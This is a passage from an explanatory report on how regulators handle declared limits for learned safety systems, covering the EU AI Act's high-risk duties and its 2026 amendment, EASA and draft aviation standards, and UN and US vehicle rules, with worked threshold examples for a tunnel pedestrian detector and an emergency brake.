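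Trask and colleagues used such hardware to test Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential safety questions that no model had processed before. The evaluation institute AVERI handled the encrypted questions and assessed the answers, while Google kept the weights secret. The trial showed that one organisation can test another's secret model on secret questions, but AVERI still had to trust Google. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, which was proprietary. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code. Google also owned the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An auditor who suspected Google of cheating would want a different company to verify it.

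Even a flawless enclave can prove only which model was tested, which test was run and what the result was. It cannot show whether the 46,000 test encounters resembled real traffic, or whether the person who approved the brake had seen the results for rainy nights. A provider can reasonably keep its weights secret, but that does not justify withholding the domain, the miss counts or the approval record from a certifier, because none of these would let a competitor copy the network.

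## The EU AI Act: what must be declared, recorded and kept

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to keep many of these records. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include hiring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment.

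The emergency brake is a safety component, but most of the Act does not apply to it directly. Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, where the Act's requirements take effect only once regulators write them into the rules for that sector. A better example is a fixed camera system that watches motorway tunnels for people on foot and turns the entrance signals red when it detects one. It has to meet the Act's requirements directly because Annex III covers safety components in the management of road traffic.

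### The law after the 2026 amendment

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

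The amendment did not touch Articles 9, 12, 13, 15, 18 and 19 or Annex IV, which contain most of the duties relevant to declared limits. It changed parts of four other articles:

- Article 11: small and medium-sized firms, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies have to accept it.
- Article 17: the rule that a provider may scale its quality management to its size now expressly covers small mid-caps.
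- Article 43: the assessment of Annex I products now includes the provider's quality management system, and notified bodies have a transitional route into the work.
- Article 72: the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a binding one.

The Commission may still reduce some of the unchanged duties. By August 2027, it must specify where it will limit the requirements for products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, because their own laws already give equivalent protection. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

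Systems first sold before the new dates are also exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling new units of the same type and model. A provider could install its first tunnel system in November 2027 and go on selling identical ones without the documentation the Act requires. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid significant design changes, even those that would make a system safer. For systems intended for public authorities, as many tunnel systems would be, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

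### Which limits the Act requires

The Act requires providers to describe a system's domain only loosely. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition of "intended purpose", which covers the specific context and conditions of use. The term therefore combines what engineers separate into intended purpose and operational domain. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state this purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. Article 10 requires data sets to take account of the system's intended setting. None of these provisions requires ranges or units, so a provider could write "well-lit tunnels" where an engineer would want a light level in lux.

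Article 9, on risk management, contains the clearest requirement for an acceptance threshold. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A provider that picks the threshold after seeing the results is breaking the law. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must also be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgement or on what scale, so the provider initially decides.

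Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The threshold in Article 9 determines whether the provider may release the system, while the declared accuracy lets the buyer know what to expect from it. If the system later performs worse, the buyer and the authorities can compare its performance with the published figure. Both numbers depend on the provider's choice of metrics, data and pass mark.

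The Act does not require providers to declare an invariant. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that the people who oversee a system be able, as appropriate, to halt it in a safe state. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. The tunnel system's provider can declare that the software always turns the signals red within one second of a detection, and a certifier should welcome that, but the system could comply with the Act without the declaration.

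Even the Act's prohibitions are not always invariants. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. But if the provider did not intend a system for this use, selling it is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. One image that gets past such a system's safeguards therefore does not prove a breach, although it would if the ban were an invariant.

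The Act uses events rather than rates as trigger thresholds. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to check whether the system still complies. If the provider has reason to think it does not, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, within at most 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. The Act sets no miss rate at which a provider must act, so a provider that wants a warning before anyone is hurt must choose its own.

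### An extract from the documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The required contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which begins with the system's intended purpose, the provider's name, and the version and its relation to earlier ones. An extract for the tunnel system might look like this, with illustrative figures:

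| Entry | Content | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Detects people on foot in motorway tunnels and turns the entrance signals red. Version 3.2, retrained from 3.1. | Annex IV |
| Domain | Fixed cameras 4 to 6 m above the road and at most 80 m apart; at least 20 lux at the road surface; no smoke. Outside these conditions, the system alerts the control room. | Article 13, Annex IV |
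| Acceptance threshold | Misses at most 1 person in 200. A person whom the system has not detected after 10 seconds counts as missed. Fixed on 1 March 2027, with a test of 1,400 staged crossings and no more than 2 misses. | Article 9 |
| Test result | 2 misses, 4 to 28 May 2027. The head of testing signed and dated the report. | Annex IV |
| Declared accuracy | Detects at least 99.5% of people within 10 seconds, and at least 98% of people lying on the road (150 staged cases, none missed). | Articles 13 and 15 |
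| Residual risk | About 300 people a year enter the ten tunnels on foot. At the threshold, the system would miss 1.5 of them. Staff watching screens now miss about 15. The safety director judged this acceptable on 10 June 2027. | Article 9 |
| Log | Time, camera, confidence score, signal command, any override by staff, model version and settings. Kept for 24 months. | Articles 12 and 19 |
| Planned changes | Retraining up to twice a year on images from the same type of camera. Each version must pass the same test. | Article 43, Annex IV |
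| Monitoring | Three confirmed misses in 12 months start a review within five working days. | Article 72 |

The test is reasonably strict, since a system that misses more than 1 person in 200 has at most a 3% chance of passing. But none of the numbers in the table comes from the Act. Another provider could set its threshold at 1 in 20, record that its own safety director found this acceptable, and produce equally complete documentation. An authority could later object that this level of accuracy is not "appropriate", but the Act contains no figure to support the objection.

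Annex IV has no separate entry for the threshold or for the date on which the provider fixed it. It does require the provider to name its metrics, explain why they suit the system and include test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. The documentation as a whole must also demonstrate compliance with Article 9, so an assessor can still ask for proof that the threshold was set before the test. A careful provider would therefore record the dates of both.

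### Logs, retention and quality management

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems decide which events are relevant. Article 12 does not require logs to identify the model version, which an investigator would need, or to be tamper-evident, which an investigator would want.

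Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and any decisions by notified bodies for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. Article 19 requires the provider to keep only the logs under its control, for at least six months. Data protection law is one reason for the shorter period, because logs from cameras can contain personal data.

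Keeping logs for only six months limits what an outsider can check. If 300 people a year enter the tunnels on foot, six months of logs cover about 150 of them. Even if other evidence shows that the system missed none, 150 cases are only enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 1 in 50. Establishing the declared 1 in 200 takes about 600 cases, or two years of logs, which is why the extract specifies 24 months. If a provider deleted the raw logs earlier and kept only the counts, an outsider would have to trust those counts.

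Article 17 requires a written quality management system that covers how and how often the provider tests, how it manages data and modifications, how it reports incidents, and what management and other staff are responsible for. This assignment of responsibilities is the Act's version of the rule that somebody must be accountable for a limit. It is weaker than a reactor's technical specifications because the provider must divide responsibilities only in general terms and need not name the person who approved a particular threshold.

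### When a change needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Extending the tunnel system to detect fires would change its purpose and so require a new assessment. Unplanned retraining would require one only if it affected compliance, which the provider is the first to judge.

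Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant.

This makes the plan for changes itself a declared limit. A plan such as "We will retrain the model to improve its accuracy" would allow almost any change, so an assessor should reject it. The extract's plan limits how often the model may be retrained and where the images may come from, and it sets a test that each new version must pass, so an auditor can tell whether version 3.3 stayed within the plan. The plan should also provide for fresh test cases, because reusing one test set would gradually weaken the test as developers learn what passes.

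### Who checks the provider

| System | How the assessment works | Is a notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Yes, unless the provider meets that condition |
| All other Annex III uses, including the tunnel system | The provider assesses itself | No |
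| Annex I, Section A products, such as medical devices and lifts | The product law's own procedure, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements | If the product law requires one |
| Annex I, Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | The sector's own rules | Depends on those rules |

For most Annex III uses, Article 43 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) prescribes a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see the threshold, the test or the approval before the tunnel system goes into service. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documents afterwards, and breaches of a provider's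 duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The legislators justified this division in the preamble to the 2024 Act. They limited third-party assessment in the initial phase because certifiers were experienced in product safety, while systems for hiring or policing pose different kinds of risk. They also empowered the Commission to extend it to other Annex III uses later. The reasoning is plausible for a hiring tool, but much less so for the tunnel system. Only the provider has had to examine that system's threshold, although the risks to drivers and pedestrians are physical ones that product certifiers already know.

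When a biometric system is intended for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority carries out any required third-party assessment in place of a notified body.

Some Section A product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment confirms that adding a high-risk AI system does not remove this option. But the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system, so it cannot use the option until those exist.

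Notified bodies that already work under a product law may also assess AI systems covered by that law, provided the authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised" in the full legal sense, and a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may choose another method but must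 then explain in its technical documentation how that method satisfies the law.

For the tunnel system, a standard might specify how to stage test crossings, how to count misses and what miss rate is acceptable. A provider that passed the test would no longer have to defend its interpretation of "appropriate", and an authority could repeat the test. Without a standard, the provider and the authority have to argue about what the word means for each system.

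The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the work. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and, as it later told the European Ombudsman, found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their requirements. It also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could not serve for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its objectives differ from the Act's. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported on measures in October 2025 to speed up the delayed work.

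By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only the standard on quality management. It can help a certifier check whether a company has a procedure for setting and approving limits, but not judge whether 1 miss in 200 is a good limit or decide how many crossings to stage. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only after it is cited in the Official Journal.

### Should standards bodies set the thresholds?

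Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how these standards are drafted. It relied on a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and a 2024 judgment in which the Court found an overriding public interest in access to the harmonised standards at issue. The group argued that the drafting should therefore be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

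The Commission replied that the Court's reasoning does not extend to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry. The Commission answered the charge that large technology companies dominate the committee by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure combines very different groups, and an "independent" may have clients. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

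In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which do not bind the Commission or the standards bodies.

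There are good reasons to give standards bodies much of the work. Their committees include engineers who know how cameras and detectors fail, and they can revise a test method without waiting for Parliament to amend a law. The Commission's review criteria also make auditing easier by requiring reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not satisfy the law.

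These safeguards are weakest for the acceptable failure rate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it may check whether a standard fits the law but may not interfere with its technical content. If 1 miss in 200 counts as technical content, a private committee decides how much danger people in tunnels must accept, and the public cannot read the minutes. Fundamental rights raise a similar difficulty. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including them in a product safety law might look like a new challenge for standards. Experience with machines and materials is little help to a committee deciding how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject.

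It would be better for standards bodies to define what counts as a miss, how to stage the crossings and how to calculate the confidence, and for a public authority to set the rate. The Commission could set it through "common specifications", which Article 41 allows it to adopt if standards are late or inadequate, and which create the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to adopt any, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. If the standards cover mainly procedure, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the provider will still choose the rate.

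## Aviation and road vehicles: numbers or a safety case

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, so their own regulators decide how to approve learned systems. A regulator can publish numbers and test procedures that every product must meet, or it can ask each manufacturer for a safety case and judge the argument. Under a numerical rule, the emergency brake might have to stop a car short of a pedestrian dummy in all 20 runs of a set test. In a safety case, the manufacturer would have to explain why the brake is safe enough on real streets, and could use track tests, fleet data and proofs as evidence.

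Aviation regulators have long set numerical limits for failures, but they approve software on evidence of how developers specified, wrote and tested it, because testing cannot confirm that it meets the strictest limits. They have not yet settled what evidence to require for software that learned its behaviour from data.

### EASA's proposals

EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for bringing the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation rules, on 10 November 2025. The proposal, which is not yet binding, contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not replied to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

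In the meantime, applicants can use EASA's concept paper. In Issue 2 (March 2024), EASA warned that the paper's objectives were not definitive guidance but said it might refer to them in individual certification projects. An applicant may therefore have to meet some of them before any general rule exists. EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026.

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by the part people play. The examples here are illustrative:

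| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting old maintenance records |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Taxiing an aircraft while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone with nobody at the controls |

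A system's level does not measure how dangerous its failure would be. A Level 1 system that recommends a landing path could contribute to a crash, while a Level 3 robot that inspects a hangar roof might harm nobody. EASA therefore wants evidence in proportion to both the risk and people's reliance on the system. It applies the same principle to tools. A program that looks for cracks in X-ray images of a wing may need no qualification of its own if an inspector independently checks every image. The program does need qualification if the inspector looks only at the images it flags, because nobody would notice a crack it missed.

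Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and to symbolic AI (which applies explicit rules or knowledge). At the lower levels, the fallback can be a pilot, although EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The pilot also needs training, a clear alert and a workable way to take over. At Level 3 there may be no pilot to alert, so the provider has to declare a runtime monitor and a fallback that work without one.

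EASA replaces the tracing of requirements to lines of code with learning assurance, which is evidence about how developers turned data into a model. The developer of a pedestrian detector would have to define the detector's requirements and control how people collect, select and label the images. The developer would then have to test the network on images not used in training, check how disturbances affect its outputs, and record the exact version tested.

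All of this evidence has to apply to the declared operational domain. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the tests include normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. For a collision-avoidance network, examples could be a routine encounter, an encounter with a faulty position report, and an encounter at the top of the permitted altitude range.

EASA asks for "an appropriate level of performance" from a model, and the AI Act likewise asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The word can be more specific in aviation, because developers must link their evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment, which already contains numerical limits for each kind of failure.

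EASA expects monitoring after approval for declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and incidents. Its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators lists these as questions for the applicant but sets no numerical thresholds for action, so the applicant would have to propose its own.

### The industry standard is still a draft

The machine-learning equivalent of DO-178C will be ED-324/ARP6983, which Europe's EUROCAE and the American SAE International have been developing together since 2019 and have not yet published. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gave the previous target as June 2026. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

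Under that draft, developers start with an ordinary hazard analysis, then draw a boundary around what the standard calls a machine learning constituent, meaning one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. The constituent's performance and data quality requirements come from the surrounding system. Developers must also meet a list of objectives for the constituent, which become stricter as the potential severity of a failure increases.

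The draft also treats a finished model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network that is expected to make mistakes can still count as correct, because the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is correct if the requirement allows that rate, so the judgement depends entirely on the threshold.

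The first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, and it will leave out information security and human factors. Developers will not be allowed to use it for anything above design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. In the ADIMA test system described earlier, they could not use it for the network that recognises emergency lighting, because that network needs level A.

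The committee presents the cap at level C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cap also keeps the required reliability low enough to check by testing. Level C normally applies to failures that regulators class as "major", which are limited to about one in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots need a function once in 10 hours, it may fail in at most 1 of 10,000 uses. About 30,000 independent simulated uses without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence. For a catastrophic failure, the same calculation gives 300 million uses.

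Issue 3 of EASA's guidance already covers reinforcement learning, which the standards committee plans to add only in the standard's second edition. The committee's analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance, the FAA says it wants to work within the existing certification system, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The draft standard fits this approach well. Its developers presented it at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025, but the FAA can accept it only after it is published.

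### Regulation 157 and its numbers

Road regulators began with numerical requirements. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes on motorway-type roads and the driver has to take over on request. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation gives minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. The required time gap rises from 1.1 seconds at 10 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. Anyone with a test track and a measuring device can check whether a car keeps these distances. Keeping them does not prove that the car can always stop in time. With the braking and response assumptions used earlier, the RSS formula would require about 30 metres at 60 km/h.

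Another rule defines which collisions the car must avoid when a slower vehicle cuts in front of it. It has to avoid the collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / 12 + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the formula in the EU's later rule for fully automated vehicles, described earlier, except that the EU rule allows 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35. The first term follows from the assumed braking of 6 metres per second squared. Shedding a closing speed of v at that rate takes v²/12 metres, and the car would cover those metres in v/12 seconds if it did not brake. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the car must avoid the collision if it has more than 1.04 seconds, or 8.7 metres.

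Regulation 157 includes guidance that models a competent and careful driver as taking 0.4 seconds to perceive a danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Manufacturers must also document and defend their safety concept, but an approval under the regulation means that the car met certain published figures, which are the same for every manufacturer.

The formulas are feasible because the task is narrow. Vehicles on a motorway all travel in roughly the same direction, and the law keeps pedestrians and cyclists off the road. Writing equivalent formulas for a city junction would be much harder.

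### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts that cover automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver. Regulation 185 works through type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content, but each country must put it into its own law.

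Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that this would take about a month.

The rules place five main duties on manufacturers. The table applies them to an imaginary driverless shuttle:

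| Duty | What the manufacturer must provide | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures covering the system's whole life | Who may approve a software release, and after which tests |
| Safety case | A structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Why the shuttle can safely cross a tram line |
| ODD description | Limits on area, roads, speed, weather, light and traffic | Four named streets, up to 30 km/h, no snow |
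| In-service reporting | Prompt notice of serious events, and regular reports on trends | A report after a collision with a cyclist |
| Data recording | Records with protection against tampering, in a standard format | Camera images from the seconds around the collision |

Testing has to combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, concludes that the January draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. In March, the co-chair of the drafting group similarly described the two texts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

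The general standard of safety is the competent and careful human driver, whom manufacturers may model in their own way. Other requirements are qualitative, including one worded as an invariant, that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". In practice, this requirement may work more like a trigger threshold. A clarification proposed by SAE, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers collisions during tests by the manufacturer or the authority. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system had contributed, show that the final version addresses it. A collision would therefore start an investigation without automatically ending the application.

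In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Where the assessment provision is missing, an authority could know what a vehicle must do without knowing what evidence to ask for. The drafting group has until January 2029 to deliver its next set of amendments.

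### What the remaining numbers do

The rules still contain some numbers, but none sets an overall level of safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal that put two of them into the draft global regulation. The working party adopted a revised version later that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

One is a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. It appears beside "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", in which a vehicle that cannot continue brings itself to a safer state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Regulation 157 uses the same figure as a ceiling on planned braking when the driver fails to take over, and it may serve the same purpose in the new regulation. A car braking at that rate from 60 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop, rather than 23 metres at 6 metres per second squared, which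 gives the driver behind more time to react. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, which covers an earlier version of the proposal, calls the figure a "deceleration threshold", so it could instead mark the point at which braking counts as hard. Either way, the figure applies to a single manoeuvre and does not limit how often the vehicle may need to perform it.

The other number is a recording window for camera images, from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in 7 seconds, so the images should usually show whether a pedestrian was visible before the system reacted. The window determines what evidence is available after a crash but doesn't set a standard for whether the crash was acceptable.

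Reporting duties also contain thresholds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objects to defining reportable events by whether somebody needed "medical attention" or a vehicle needed towing. An event might then be reportable because someone bought a bandage at a pharmacy, or because one broken sensor kept a car from driving away. These complaints are fair, since reporting too many events wastes time, but if the trigger is too narrow, accidents will go unreported.

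For other performance problems, the manufacturer would have to use judgement. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers report limitations that present an unreasonable risk or exceed "expected variability or acceptable degradation". Two manufacturers could see the same decline in detection at dusk and disagree about whether to report it. A declared miss rate for dusk would remove most of the doubt.

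### Why American standards look different

American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test them afterwards and order recalls. Since no authority approves the car first, a manufacturer must be able to tell from the standard whether it complies. For example, NHTSA's 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking specifies how a car approaches a pedestrian dummy, at what speeds and in what light, and requires the car to avoid contact.

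Such a test gives a clear pass or fail, but it covers only a small part of the problem. If a car passes all 20 runs of one scenario, and the runs are independent, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fails at most about 1 time in 7 in that scenario. Twenty runs can reveal a bad brake, but they are too few to confirm a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

Existing standards also assume a human driver. NHTSA has sponsored research into the difficulties this causes for vehicles without conventional controls. If a test procedure requires someone to press the brake pedal, nobody can perform it on a shuttle without one, however well the shuttle stops. Numbers and procedures that suit one generation of products can block the next for reasons unrelated to safety.

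The United States supported the UN rules, but they do not change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting a global regulation, but may decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027.

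In their comments on the UN draft, carmakers and a consumer group unusually agree on the need for objective criteria. The Alliance, which speaks for the carmakers, argues that nobody can yet quantify the competent and careful driver, and asks for objective metrics and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026), which campaigns for stricter safety rules, considers comparison with such a driver insufficient without objective criteria. Both would benefit from a number, because the carmakers want to know when they have done enough and Consumer Reports wants to know when they have fallen short.

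The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about the safety case itself. The Alliance says that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum level of performance, and that third-party review does not make them less subjective. Consumer Reports accepts safety cases but wants NHTSA or an independent expert to evaluate them, because otherwise they would become "unreviewed self-attestations".

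The Alliance has an obvious interest in avoiding outside reviews, and its position is somewhat inconsistent. It asks for measurable requirements but would replace the ban on causing collisions with a standard of "unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure than "competent and careful".

### The argument for flexibility

Supporters of safety cases can argue that no list of tests covers everything a driverless vehicle may meet. When the EU drafted rules for such vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council objected that the listed tests dealt mainly with encounters with other vehicles, although the rules also covered city streets, where pedestrians and cyclists matter at least as much. Regulators can add tests, but only for situations they have thought of. A safety case requires the manufacturer to identify the hazards of its own vehicle and route, such as a school gate that opens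 directly onto a shuttle's lane.

A published test also becomes a design target. A manufacturer that knows the dummy will always cross from the right at 5 km/h can tune its software to that case. Authorities can vary the tests, and the UN rules let them run their own confirmatory tests, but then the vehicles that pass have not all met exactly the same standard.

Fixed requirements are even harder to apply to new designs. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model handles the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do, so there may be no separate pedestrian detector for a detection rule to cover. A safety case can accommodate such a design, because the manufacturer chooses the claims and explains how the evidence supports them.

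Flexible rules allow a manufacturer to submit a safety argument about an end-to-end model, but the evidence for that argument may be weak. Japan raised this issue in the UN group in October 2026, listing limited insight into how the model decides and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. An authority has to be willing to reject a weak argument.

Some governments might take flexibility further. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that carmakers run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers would then need neither product-specific AI tests nor re-approval of model updates. That would save them a great deal of work. But good procedures can still produce a bad update, and an authority that neither tested nor approved the new version would learn about the problem from accidents.

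### Confirmation bias

The best-known objection to safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents for decades, argues that they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The usual example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers and had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

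Defenders of safety cases reply that this case was badly prepared and badly reviewed. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to keep each one on record with its answer. For the emergency brake, a defeater might be that all the night tests took place on dry roads. Anyone who reads the case could then see whether the manufacturer ran more tests or merely explained the doubt away.

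This helps only if the reviewer is independent and has time to disagree. Fixing a number in advance gives further protection. If the safety case predicted that the brake would fail to stop for at most 2 pedestrians in a test, and it failed to stop for 9, the manufacturer has to withdraw the claim or defend a visible change to it. Without the prediction, the manufacturer could present the same 9 failures as evidence of thorough testing.

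Manufacturers can bias results under numerical rules too, by choosing favourable data and conditions where the rules leave them open. But numerical rules leave less room for this, because the authority chooses at least part of the test.

### Approvals that nobody can compare

Suppose two manufacturers model the careful driver with different reaction times, and both assume braking at 6 metres per second squared from 50 km/h:

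| Assumed reaction time | Stopping distance | If a pedestrian steps out 32 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 metres | The model driver stops in time |
| 1.5 seconds | 37 metres | The model driver hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h |

An automated car that hit this pedestrian at 25 km/h would be worse than the careful driver in one safety case and better in the other. Both manufacturers could defend their assumption with research and receive approval. A buyer or a city council would have no way to know that the two approvals were based on different standards.

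This matters more under Regulation 185 than under a national rule, because countries recognise one another's approvals. If an authority in one country accepts the weaker model, the car can go on sale in others whose authorities would have refused it. Switzerland asked in January whether the regulation's competence requirements would also apply to authorities that receive an approval. The United Kingdom explained that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. The receiving authority may therefore have nobody able to question the safety case.

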